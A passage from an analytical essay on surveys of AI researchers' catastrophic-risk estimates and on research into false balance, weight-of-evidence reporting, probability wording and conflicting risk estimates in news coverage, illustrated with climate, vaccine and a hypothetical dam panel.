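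Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The same panel estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median forecaster 70%. Members of the public, who are supposed to be more prone to panic, gave it 35%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a better than 10% chance of causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a broader event, with a threshold of only 50 deaths, no higher than one in four by 2031. The two estimates would be consistent only if the 18 risks nearly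 always occurred together, so the panels probably disagree. Both surveys also count a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. "Experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" could refer to a very expensive software failure or to the deaths of 800 million people.

### How large the worried group is

Estimates of how many AI experts are worried vary widely because each survey uses its own respondents, question and cut-off for counting someone as worried. If a survey reports only a median, readers can still infer that at least half the respondents gave that figure or a higher one.

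| Who answered | Question | Counted as worried | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,718 AI researchers (Karanam) | What worries you most about AI? | Named existential risk | 3% |
| 2,704 AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Said 25% or more | About 10% |
| The same authors | The same | Said 10% or more | 38% |
| The same authors | The same | Said 5% or more | 58% |
| 661 of those authors | Chance of extinction or disempowerment through loss of control | Said 10% or more | 51% |
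| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Chance by 2100 that AI kills over a tenth of humanity, if progress is slow | Said 10% or more | Half at most |
| The same experts | The same, if progress is rapid | Said 10% or more | Half at least |
| 111 AI experts (Field) | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | Agreed | 77% |
| 59 guests at a summit on existential risk | Chance of extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | Said 10% or more | At least 75% |

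Researchers who name extinction as their main worry are a minority, as are those who give it a probability of 25%. But more than half of the researchers who answered in 2023 gave it at least a few per cent, so calling that group a minority is misleading.

None of these results measures how many researchers share Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. The 2023 survey asked about the next century or set no deadline, and it counted disempowerment as well as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, even with rapid progress, and that catastrophe could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive. Hubinger's figure is at least twice as high, for a far worse event in less than half the time, so he is very probably in a minority, possibly a small one.

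### Whether to slow down

Surveys have also asked researchers what they would like to happen, which is closer to what governments have to decide. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents said they would feel most optimistic about humanity's future if global AI progress were slower over the next five years, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favour. These two results do not show that opinion had shifted, because someone can oppose the fastest possible development without wanting to slow down.

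On November 7, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems. The article's summary does not include the survey's name, sample size or wording. The result can't be compared directly with the 35% from 2023, because it combines people who would stop with people who would only slow down, and it concerns the most advanced systems, while the earlier question covered all AI progress. The result would also depend heavily on who took part. Field found that safety researchers mostly wanted human-level AI to arrive "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided, so a sample with many safety researchers could produce a majority for slowing down even if no one had changed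 their mind.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. So many signatures from people with direct knowledge of the work make Coxon's concern look much less solitary. But the petition, like the climate scientists' letter to the Nordic ministers, gives no count of the people who declined to sign. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, which is less than asking for a slowdown. Someone who hopes never to use those tools could also sign it.

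## Giving both sides equal room in the news

Few people read surveys of AI researchers, so most learn that experts disagree from news reports. A reporter with a few hundred words must decide how much space to give each side. British and American journalists have traditionally quoted someone from each side and treated them alike. This protects reporters from accusations of bias and works well for election campaigns. But when evidence or expert opinion lies heavily on one side, equal space produces what critics call false balance.

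### Counting the balanced articles

The best-known study of false balance concerns American reporting on climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched four leading newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They found 3,543, excluding editorials and letters, and read a random sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Among the 340, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% mentioned both views but made clear that the human contribution was real, which came closest to what climate scientists thought. A further 6% presented only the human contribution, and the remaining 6% stressed doubts about it.

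In 1988 and 1989 most coverage of global warming emphasised the human contribution. Articles giving both sides equal room became the norm in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first assessment, as the issue became partisan and reporters began to quote a small group of sceptics regularly. The sceptics' backers valued such coverage, and an industry plan leaked in 1998 proposed to measure its success partly by the share of news articles that questioned climate science. Balance was also practical for reporters who lacked the time or training to check a scientific claim, because they could quote an opponent instead.

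Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 newspaper articles on what to do about global warming, and found that 78% gave roughly equal attention to urgent, compulsory measures and to cautious, voluntary ones. They considered this bias too, because they thought scientists generally agreed that governments must act at once. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had reported the science badly, but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. The objection is right, and it applies to any warning. A newspaper can give equal room to residents who want a reservoir emptied and residents who want it kept full without misreporting what the engineers think of the dam.

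Newspapers have since changed a good deal. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues, including one of the two Boykoffs, sampled 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They judged 2,662 of the articles relevant to the causes of climate change. Of those, 2,397 (90%) accurately described human activity as a significant cause, 150 (6%) were falsely balanced, and 113 (4%) denied or played down the human role. Coverage was less accurate in Canada's *National Post*, Britain's *Daily Mail* and Australia's *Daily Telegraph*, all historically conservative, than in the other newspapers.

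The 53% and 6% figures are not directly comparable, because the later sample covers more countries and includes letters and editorials. But an earlier study of American newspapers also found false balance declining in 2005 and 2006. McAllister and colleagues were partly responding to writers who kept citing the 2004 paper as proof of a current problem, though they think the problem persists. They cite a 2020 analysis by Wetts, which found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as those calling for it. Another study found that journalists still quote people who reject climate science, but now tend to tell readers that those people are wrong.

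### One comment from each side

Counting articles doesn't measure what readers conclude from them. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed all participants exactly how many experts stood on each side, which is much better information than a newspaper usually gives. Some also read one short comment from each side, and Koehler tested whether the comments would distort these readers' sense of the balance of expert opinion even though they had seen the numbers.

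Three of his experiments used film critics' reviews. In each, between 195 and 301 Americans estimated the scores out of 100 that a review website had given ten unnamed films. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good, and were lukewarm or divided about the other five. A table showed how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed or negative. One group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such.

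People who read the excerpts as well as the table separated the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply. Koehler measured the difference with d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and found values of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 in the three experiments. At 0.29, a random person who had seen only the table would separate the films better than a random person who had also read the excerpts about 58% of the time. At 0.59 the figure is about 66%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

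These effects are modest. In the experiment with the smallest effect, the group with excerpts gave the good films 88 on average and the other group gave them 90. The groups with excerpts also estimated the scores significantly less accurately in only one of the three experiments. But the largest effect came when Koehler made participants rate each excerpt, which forced them to pay attention to it. He suspects that the effect would be stronger in ordinary news, where readers tend to notice a quotation more than a statistic. That seems plausible, though his participants were earning 25 cents for about five minutes' work and may not read as newspaper readers do.

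For another experiment, he recruited 402 people and analysed the answers of 393. Each person read one statement about economics, along with the percentages of a panel of leading American economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Half the statements had strong support from the panel, which was divided on the rest.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random panel members share a view |
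|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

Koehler asked participants how much the economists agreed, how likely two of them were to share an opinion, and how many of another 20 would agree with the statement. Participants could calculate the second answer from the percentages (see the last column). But those who also read a comment from each side perceived much less agreement about the carbon tax and taxi fares than those who saw only the numbers. They were also less inclined to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments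 had little effect on judgments about the two issues on which the economists were divided.

The effect was weakest, and not statistically significant, when Koehler asked how many of another 20 economists would agree. Because that question asked for a number, people may have relied more on the percentages. It made no difference whether the percentages came before or after the comments. The order of the speakers did matter in one respect. People were more willing to let the panel guide policy when the economist who agreed with the statement spoke first (an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale) than when the dissenter did (2.87).

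Koehler suggests four possible causes. People may not allow enough for how journalists choose comments. In a 1980 experiment, participants who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard thought worse of guards in general, although the researchers had told them that this guard was unusually cruel. Two speakers may also suggest two camps, and people who divide a question in two tend to move towards giving each half equal weight. Seeing experts contradict each other may leave people with a general feeling of uncertainty. Finally, readers may decide that the comments cancel out, but still let them weaken the influence of the useful numbers. Koehler thinks this last cause less likely than the others, because two mild film reviews that did not conflict had no comparable effect.

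### Experiments on vaccines and the climate

Koehler chose subjects on which few people have strong opinions. Other researchers used the subjects that had started the argument over equal coverage. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read an article with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with claims on only one side, or something unrelated. Scientists have thoroughly discredited the link. Those who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts disagreed about it.

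In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) analysed answers from 714 Americans. People who had read no article estimated, on average, that 69% of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing global warming. Among those who had read an article presenting the views of both mainstream scientists and contrarians, the average was 64%. The true figure is about 97%, so the balanced article increased the underestimate from 28 points to 33. It had no significant effect on whether people themselves accepted that humans were warming the planet, or on which policies they supported. Years of such articles may do much more harm than one, but this experiment can't show that.

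Imundo (2021) ran three experiments with David Rapp, a psychologist at Northwestern University. Contrarian views lowered people's estimates of agreement among climate experts even when the mainstream view appeared beside them, and the contrarian's level of expertise made no difference. This counts against the hope of Anderson and other philosophers that laypeople will rank speakers by their credentials. According to Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp thinks that people who hear two sides sometimes settle on the more comforting one, taking one person's reassurance as a reason not to worry.

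The dissenters raised an alarm in the vaccine experiment and denied one in the climate experiments. Equal room helped them in both cases, making vaccines seem less clearly safe and the agreement on global warming seem weaker. If Rapp is right about comfort, dissenters who warn should gain less from equal room than dissenters who reassure, but none of these researchers compared the two directly.

Doubt about safety can spread without any named dissenter. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recently replaced a statement that there was no evidence linking vaccines to autism with one that stresses uncertainty. Nautilus' *Vaccine hesitancy in an era of misinformation* describes an online experiment in which researchers showed more than 2,900 American adults one of the two statements. Those who read the newer statement thought side effects were more likely than those who read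 the older one did.

Terzian, in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, argues that audiences misled by balanced coverage may be reasoning quite well from what they hear. Her example is a 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire debate on whether climate change is real, in which one of the guests was a well-known denier. A listener who trusts the BBC can reasonably take the invitation as a sign that the guest is credible, and the debate as a sign that the evidence hasn't settled the matter. Both conclusions were false, but few listeners could check the science for themselves, and the BBC was one of their main sources on what scientists thought. Terzian adds in a footnote that listeners need not infer an even split, only that both sides have cleared some minimum standard.

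### Saying where most experts stand

Many researchers prefer that journalists avoid false balance through weight-of-evidence reporting rather than by leaving dissenters out. In this approach, journalists present several views and say how many experts, and how much evidence, support each. Sharon Dunwoody, who studies science journalism, pointed out in 2005 that reporters don't have to work out who is right, only where most experts think the truth lies. A competent reporter can do this by telephone.

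Telling readers how experts line up behind competing claims helps, up to a point. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, found that it can remove some of the extra uncertainty that lopsided disputes create in readers' minds. Cook and colleagues found a much larger improvement when people read that 97% of climate scientists agree before they read the balanced article. These readers' average estimate of agreement was 86%, compared with 69% among people who had read neither. Explaining how fake debates are staged, without giving the figure, brought the estimate only to 70%. In Imundo and Rapp's experiments, participants gave contrarians less weight when reminded of what most experts think.

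These gains are compatible with Koehler's gloomier results. Cook and colleagues compared readers who had the number with readers who did not, and found that it helped greatly. Koehler gave everyone the numbers and found that conflicting comments still undid part of the benefit. In a *New York Times* article reprinted as University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016), he called weight-of-evidence reporting an imperfect remedy.

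How reporters present the numbers also seems to matter. Koehler cites one experiment in which readers remained partly misled when the article described an expert only as "one of the few who disagrees". In another, numbers helped readers more when they appeared beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

Giving each side one speaker can make experts look evenly split, so a broadcaster might instead invite guests in proportion to expert opinion. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) tested something close to this in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, which reports three experiments with 887 people, mostly German university students. Participants read about an invented disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion with either three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, or five advocates and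 one opponent. Watching the discussion made people less willing to have the vaccine, and the five-to-one panel did not reduce this effect any more than the even one.

A written explanation of false balance, which some participants read before the discussion, slightly reduced the damage, though in one of the two experiments it had no significant benefit for people's general attitude to the vaccine. An advocate who answered the opponent's claims on air helped considerably more. If this holds outside the laboratory, a producer would do better to find one guest who can rebut a bad argument than to add four more who agree with the first advocate.

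Corrections from journalists may also stop working once people's loyalties are at stake. Jenkins and Gomez (2024), in *Trump Lies, Truth Dies?*, tested coverage of claims about voter fraud in American elections. Before the election, journalists' explicit corrections reduced belief in fraud equally among Democrats and Republicans, but afterwards they did not reduce it among Republicans.

### When the dissenters are many and are warning

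None of these experiments showed readers a panel on which a tenth or a third of the experts warned of a disaster that the rest thought unlikely. The researchers were interested in settled facts and tiny dissenting groups, such as the 3% of climate scientists who do not accept that humans are warming the planet. The nearest evidence comes from two economic issues in Koehler's work on which the experts were divided. Reading comments from each side barely changed what people thought of the panel. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that hearing one speaker from each side misleads people less when experts really are divided. But the dissenting share on his panels was 2%, 4%, 24% or 36%, so he did not test a minority of about 10%. His experts also weren't predicting a catastrophe, and readers may treat such a warning very differently from a claim about taxi fares.

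Studies of false balance mostly measure how far readers think experts agree, and don't measure how likely readers think the disaster is. For a low-probability, high-stakes risk, the probability matters more. An experimenter could easily fill this gap by varying the number of warning experts from 2 to 40 in 100, adding or omitting a comment from each camp, and asking readers how likely they now think the disaster is. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020), which covers 48 experiments, treats disagreement among experts as one of four kinds of uncertainty. Disagreement about a probability usually comes with another kind, since each expert is also unsure.

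Nobody has yet run the experiment, but arithmetic gives a rough idea of the errors to expect. On the earlier panel, ten engineers put the chance of a burst at 50% and ninety put it at 0.1%. If a newspaper quotes one engineer from each camp and a reader gives them equal weight, the reader will put the chance at about 25%. A reader who hears only from the majority will put it at 0.1%. The linear pool, which averages all 100 estimates, is 5.1%.

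| Engineers who say 50%, out of 100 | Linear pool | Reader of an equal-sides report | Reader of a majority-only report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 20% | 25% | 0.1% |

Giving both sides equal room exaggerates the danger enormously when one engineer is worried, about fivefold when ten are, and very little when forty are. Leaving out the worried engineers understates the danger, and the error grows with their number. Whether either error matters depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose ten engineers are worried and emptying the reservoir costs $1 million, so the action threshold is 1%. Readers who hear both sides will overestimate the danger but still vote correctly to empty it, while those who hear only the majority will vote to leave it full. If emptying it cost $10 million, the threshold would be 10%, and the readers who heard both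 sides would be the ones who voted wrongly.

Real readers won't follow this arithmetic exactly. Koehler's participants kept most of what they had learned from the table, and a reader who knows how journalists choose guests will not assume that two guests are equally likely to be right. But the table shows why a rule that suits climate denial can fail elsewhere. Terzian's radio listener wrongly concluded that the evidence had not settled the matter, whereas a listener who heard two AI researchers argue about extinction would correctly draw the same conclusion.

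The remedies need care for the same reason. Schmid and colleagues' written explanation of false balance did not say whether the coming discussion was falsely balanced, so viewers had to decide for themselves. Viewers who saw it before a debate on AI might learn to ignore a large part of the field. The phrase "most experts disagree" can mislead in a similar way when the experts differ over a probability. Most AI researchers probably disagree with Hubinger's figure, but a reader may take that to mean that they see no danger. The median respondent in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, however, gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance.

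A debate between two guests can also make experts seem split into two camps when they actually differ over how likely a catastrophe is. Producers like a clear clash, so they tend to pair someone who expects doom with someone who scoffs at it. In the 2023 survey, nearly half the respondents gave the worst outcome a chance of between 5% and 25%, and neither guest would represent their view.

### What the BBC and NPR have told their journalists

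Two large broadcasters have put the weight-of-evidence approach into their rules. The BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, commissioned a review that criticised some of the broadcaster's science coverage for false balance. In 2014 the Trust stressed that journalists should try to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and make it clear to audiences. In *The Distorting Reality of ‘False Balance’ in the Media*, vanden Heuvel welcomed the Trust's conclusion that on a subject like climate change some views have much less scientific substance than others, and thought it unusual for a big media organisation to act on the problem. The BBC also ran training in which staff learned that impartiality takes more than including a wide range of views, according to PsyPost.

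In its 2012 ethics handbook, NPR, the American public radio network, told its journalists that if the evidence in a controversy weighs heavily on one side, they should say so. It said the aim is to seek the truth, not to produce stories that merely look balanced.

Broadcasters do not always follow rules of this kind. The Cambridgeshire debate aired four years after the Trust issued its instructions. In 2022 the BBC's director of editorial policy said that everyone, including people who believe the Earth is flat, should expect the broadcaster to represent their views appropriately.

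The BBC Trust asked about agreement among scientists, while NPR asks about evidence. On vaccines and autism, both standards lead to the same conclusion, because scientists agree as a result of large studies. They can lead to different conclusions about a danger without precedent. Many of the AI experts in Field's survey barely knew a central argument that AI is dangerous, so a majority could be unworried without having much evidence on its side. A reporter who follows the BBC's wording would tell the audience which view is more common, but one who follows NPR's would also have to find out whether the majority had looked into the question, and might have to report that neither side has strong evidence.

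### One panel, three news items

Suppose the 100 engineers publish their estimates, and the ten who say 50% are worried about a crack in the face of the dam. Three reporters get the same press release, and one of them quotes both sides.

> **Engineers clash over dam safety**
>
> Engineers disagree about whether the dam above the town will hold through the winter. "It could easily go," said one member of an expert panel that reported yesterday, pointing to a crack in the concrete. "That dam is sound," said another member.

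The next reporter decides that ten engineers in a hundred are too few to mention.

> **Experts see little danger from dam**
>
> Engineers reported yesterday that the dam above the town is very unlikely to burst this winter. They put the chance at one in a thousand and said residents had no reason to change their plans.

The last one reports the whole distribution and the reasons for it.

> **One engineer in ten sees even odds of dam burst; others say one in a thousand**
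>
> Ninety of the 100 engineers on a panel that reported yesterday think there is about a one-in-1,000 chance that the dam above the town will burst this winter. The other ten put it at one in two. They disagree about a crack in the concrete. The ten believe it runs deep and will widen when the reservoir fills. The ninety think it is shallow and formed as the concrete dried, and point out that it has not grown in 20 years. Drilling to find out would take three weeks, and nobody has done it. Emptying the reservoir for the winter would cost $1 million, and a burst would do about $100 million of damage.

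None of the news items misquotes an engineer on the panel. But readers of the item about a clash can't tell whether the panel split 50 to 50 or 99 to 1, and readers of the majority's view know what most of the engineers think but don't know that there is a crack. Only the long item lets readers make up their own minds, whether they prefer to trust the ninety or to average the estimates. It also lets them ask why nobody has drilled, since drilling is probably the most useful thing the town could do next.

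The long item has drawbacks. It is more than twice the length of either of the others, and few editors would like its headline. It leaves out quotations because Koehler's experiments suggest that a vivid remark from each camp would pull readers away from the numbers, but the reasons it gives for each camp's view might have a weaker form of the same effect. His result about the order of speakers also suggests that readers may be more relaxed if the ninety come first than if the ten do. Starting with the larger group at least follows a rule that doesn't depend on the reporter's opinion.

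A reporter can write this kind of item only if somebody has polled the experts. Reporters covering Coxon's resignation had no poll on Hubinger's exact claim, but they had the 2023 survey. In a sentence or two, they could have added its median estimate, the share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, and the low response rate. Zeteo collected nine warnings but told readers nothing about the thousands of researchers who had not posted.

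## How wording and conflicting numbers change what people hear

If ninety engineers give the dam a one-in-1,000 chance of bursting, a reporter could write that a burst is "very unlikely" or that there is "a very small chance" of one. Both phrases describe the same estimate, but readers react to them differently. Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by wording while the information stays the same. Readers can also misinterpret the figures when two experts give different ones. Some experiments suggest that the public takes improbable dangers too lightly, and others that it takes them too seriously.

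### "Unlikely" and "a small possibility"

The IPCC tells its authors to call an outcome "unlikely" if its probability is below 33%. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments on this choice of word, with 4,150 people. They compared negative phrases such as "unlikely", which draw attention to the chance that something will not happen, with positive ones such as "a small possibility", which draw attention to the chance that it will.

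In one experiment, 481 British residents finished a sentence about a flood. After "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 97% chose a reason against a flood, such as the area's distance from the river. After "There is a small possibility", only 20% did. Yet people took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability (about 24%) than "a small possibility" (about 19%).

The same people imagined a television discussion in which a climate scientist said it was unlikely that temperatures would rise by 3 °C. About 48% thought this scientist disagreed with the others, and 22% thought the scientist agreed. When the scientist spoke of "a small possibility" instead, 22% thought the scientist disagreed and 47% thought the scientist agreed. The rest said they could not tell.

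People may hear disagreement in "unlikely" because they use the word to contradict each other. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, speakers more often described a 30% probability as "unlikely" if someone had just said 50%, and as "a chance" if someone had just said 10%. People also associate the word with outcomes that no evidence supports. Juanchich and colleagues showed participants a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise, then asked some which amount was "unlikely" and others which had "a small possibility". About 60% of the first group picked an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% of the second. The 86% of participants who passed a comprehension test made this choice as often as those who failed, so misreading the graph does not explain it.

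This is a problem for anyone describing a low-probability, high-stakes risk, because readers who think an "unlikely" disaster lies outside the scientists' projections may ignore one that the projections include. The impression of disagreement would sometimes be correct, though. When the ninety engineers call a burst unlikely, someone on the panel does disagree. The word would mislead readers about the unanimous panel, where all 100 engineers give the same 10%.

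### Less agreement, but not always less worry

In another of the experiments, 802 people each read one version of a projection by the IPCC about warming of 3 °C.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | People who focused on its happening | Average concern score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| There is a small probability | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
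| It is likely that warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The wording changed what people thought about and how much agreement they perceived, but the differences in concern were too small to be significant. Juanchich and colleagues had expected otherwise. One participant suggested that "unlikely" could itself cause alarm, because it sounded like someone denying how bad things were. That seems a good guess, since a scientist who disagrees with a colleague's "unlikely" presumably thinks the event more probable. A reader may therefore think less about 3 °C of warming but also suspect that other scientists are more worried about it, and these effects on concern could cancel out.

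In a later experiment, 873 people read projections of temperature and British winter rainfall, and they were more worried when they read "a small probability" than when they read "unlikely". The effect on perceived agreement was less dependable, and it disappeared for projections more extreme than people already expected. Juanchich and colleagues conclude that "unlikely" consistently reduced concern, which is true of this experiment but not of the one in the table. They also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". Negative wording probably makes people somewhat less careful, but the evidence comes from British volunteers reading about the climate, most of whom had no decision to make.

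Juanchich and colleagues therefore recommend phrases such as "a low probability of severe drought". They would keep "unlikely" for claims that lack support, such as the claim that natural causes explain current climate change. This advice is hard to apply to a warning from an expert minority, because the majority and the minority disagree about whether the warning has support. A reporter choosing between "unlikely" and "a real possibility" is choosing between the majority's language and the minority's.

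Some people take "unlikely" to mean 5% and others 50%, and printing the figure beside the word narrows the range of interpretations. But numbers also influence how people read a forecast. In the table, "10–33%" directed people's attention to the event about as strongly as "a small probability" did. Løhre and others found in 2019 that people perceive scientists' wide prediction intervals as less certain, although a wider interval is more likely to contain the true value. If a reporter accurately says that the engineers' estimates run "from 0.1% to 50%", readers may conclude that the engineers know nothing.

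### Two studies of one risk

Readers often get two numbers from two sources, with no guidance on how to combine them. In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) tested what people do with such numbers. They asked 646 adults at a shopping mall in Greensboro, North Carolina, to imagine having to move to one of two areas. Two studies had estimated the risk of a disease in the first area, for example at 110 and 240 cases of nerve disease per million people. The second area had a single known risk, which a computer raised or lowered until the participant thought the two areas equally good. The final figure showed how the participant had combined the two estimates.

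A Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, would weight each study by its precision. If the study that found 240 cases were four times as precise as the other, it would get four-fifths of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 214. Participants had no reason to think either study was more precise, so the natural benchmark was equal weights, which give 175. Anyone who answered 240 had ignored the lower study.

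The weight a group gave the higher study is its average answer minus 110, divided by the 130-case difference between the two studies.

| Studies in the order shown | Said which study came later? | People | Median answer | Average answer | Weight on the higher study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | No | 58 | 180 | 191 | 62% |
| 240, then 110 | No | 29 | 175 | 170 | 46% |
| 110, then 240 | Yes | 94 | 185 | 197 | 67% |
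| 240, then 110 | Yes | 74 | 175 | 159 | 38% |

People gave more weight to whichever study they read last. Averaged over the two orders, the study with the higher estimate got about 54% of the weight without dates and 53% with them. When the estimates were closer together, at 150 and 200 cases, and the studies had no dates, the higher one got 56% or 57% in either order. Overall, people leaned slightly towards the more alarming figure, and the order mattered more when the estimates were far apart.

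Favouring a later study can be sensible, because it may use better methods. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Risk Communication*, a draft report on the same research for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Viscusi and Magat (1991) estimated that people gave the second study about twice the weight of the first when they knew it was newer. But the order in which two undated studies appeared on the screen would not affect a Bayesian's conclusions.

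The medians are close to 175, so the typical person roughly averaged the two numbers. Viscusi and colleagues were more worried about the people who didn't. Among those who read the higher study last, 13 of 58 in one group and 23 of 94 in the other answered 240. The researchers compared this with alarmist reactions to news about contaminated food, and feared that people at the extremes could dominate society's response to a risk. But when the lower study was newer, 18 of 74 people answered 110, so a similar share adopted the reassuring number. An audience that hears the worried engineer last may be more frightened than one that hears the same engineer first. Koehler's experiments with economists' comments also found that the order of speakers could matter.

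Another test came closer to the position of an expert minority. Participants learned that several studies of a fatal lymph cancer had found an average of 130 cases per million. Some were told that the studies ranged from 125 to 155, and others that they ranged from 105 to 135. The median answer was 130 with either range. But the average answer was significantly higher when the outlier was alarming, while a reassuring outlier had almost no effect. A high outlier can therefore raise some people's judgement of the risk even when they already know the average.

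Participants also knew that both areas were safer than where they lived. The researchers arranged this to avoid alarmist responses. People told of a danger that is new to them might lean further towards the higher figure.

Later research supports the idea that people lean toward the more alarming estimate. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, found that people gave too much weight to the higher of two risk estimates whatever its source, particularly when the experts disagreed. Smokers did so less than nonsmokers, perhaps because people who accept one well-known risk every day are less easily alarmed by others. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, calls this tendency "alarmist bias" and cites a 1997 study by Viscusi as evidence.

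### Whether leaning high is a mistake

The seriousness of nerve disease is a reason to pay more to avoid a given risk, but not to believe that the risk is higher, so it doesn't justify answering 240. Suppose two equally credible engineers put the chance of a burst at 0.5% and 1.1%. The average is 0.8%, so the expected loss from a $100 million flood is $0.8 million, which is less than the $1 million it would cost to empty the reservoir. If the town acts on 1.1% because floods are terrible, it counts the harm twice, once in the $100 million and again in the probability.

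The town may still have a good reason to empty the reservoir. If a flood would ruin the town, $100 million understates the loss, and the town should raise that figure openly. Residents may also dislike odds that nobody can state precisely, a preference called ambiguity aversion. The Greensboro experiment could not separate this dislike from a mistaken belief, because participants reported which area they would rather live in, not how large they thought the risk was. Someone who answered 191 may have believed that the risk was 175 and accepted 16 more cases per million to have a known figure. It is hard to call that preference irrational. It is much harder to defend changing one's answer because the same two numbers appeared in the opposite order.

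A reader who hears one engineer from each camp of the split panel is misled more by not knowing that only ten engineers gave the higher figure than by leaning toward that figure. Weighting the two estimates equally already puts the chance at 25%, compared with the linear pool's 5.1%. Putting 62% of the weight on the higher figure, the most that any undated group in the table did, raises the chance only to 31%. The lean might be stronger here than in the Greensboro studies, however, because the two estimates are 500-fold apart.

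### Falling back on what one already thought

When experts disagree, people can also end up trusting neither side. Cameron (2002), in *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information*, asked 608 students to forecast the average local temperature for 2011 to 2020. The students then read forecasts attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups, and made a new forecast. Cameron varied the two outside forecasts from student to student to estimate how much weight students gave each source.

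The students' new forecasts were roughly weighted averages of their old ones and the two outside forecasts, though the students did not follow Bayesian rules exactly. The further apart the outside forecasts were, the more weight students put on their own earlier one. Suppose a student expects 64 °F, and both sources predict 68.5 °F. If all three forecasts get equal weight, the new forecast is 67 °F. If the sources predict 65 °F and 72 °F instead, their average is still 68.5 °F, but the conflict might lead the student to count their own forecast twice, making the new one about 66 °F.

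Cameron reports no evidence of "alarmist learning", which is consistent with Viscusi's results. In her test, alarmist learners put more than 100% of the weight on outside information, and so overshoot the sources' estimates. Viscusi and Magat's draft report also found no such people in Greensboro. Neither result rules out a modest lean towards the higher of two estimates, which Cameron did not test. Her participants were economics students, and temperature is a milder subject than disease or extinction, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

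If people do retreat to their earlier opinions, a public split between experts may leave the audience more divided than it would otherwise be. Suppose one reader thought the chance of a burst was 1% and another thought it was 40%, and both then hear 0.1% from one engineer and 50% from another. If each reader gives every view equal weight, they end up at 17% and 30%. If each counts their own view twice because the engineers disagree, they end up at 13% and about 33%. Cameron noticed that her results could help anyone who wanted to delay action to "target campaigns of obfuscation" at the people most inclined to ignore conflicting sources. Tobacco companies had already recognized the advantage of keeping experts in apparent conflict.

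### What people blame for disagreement

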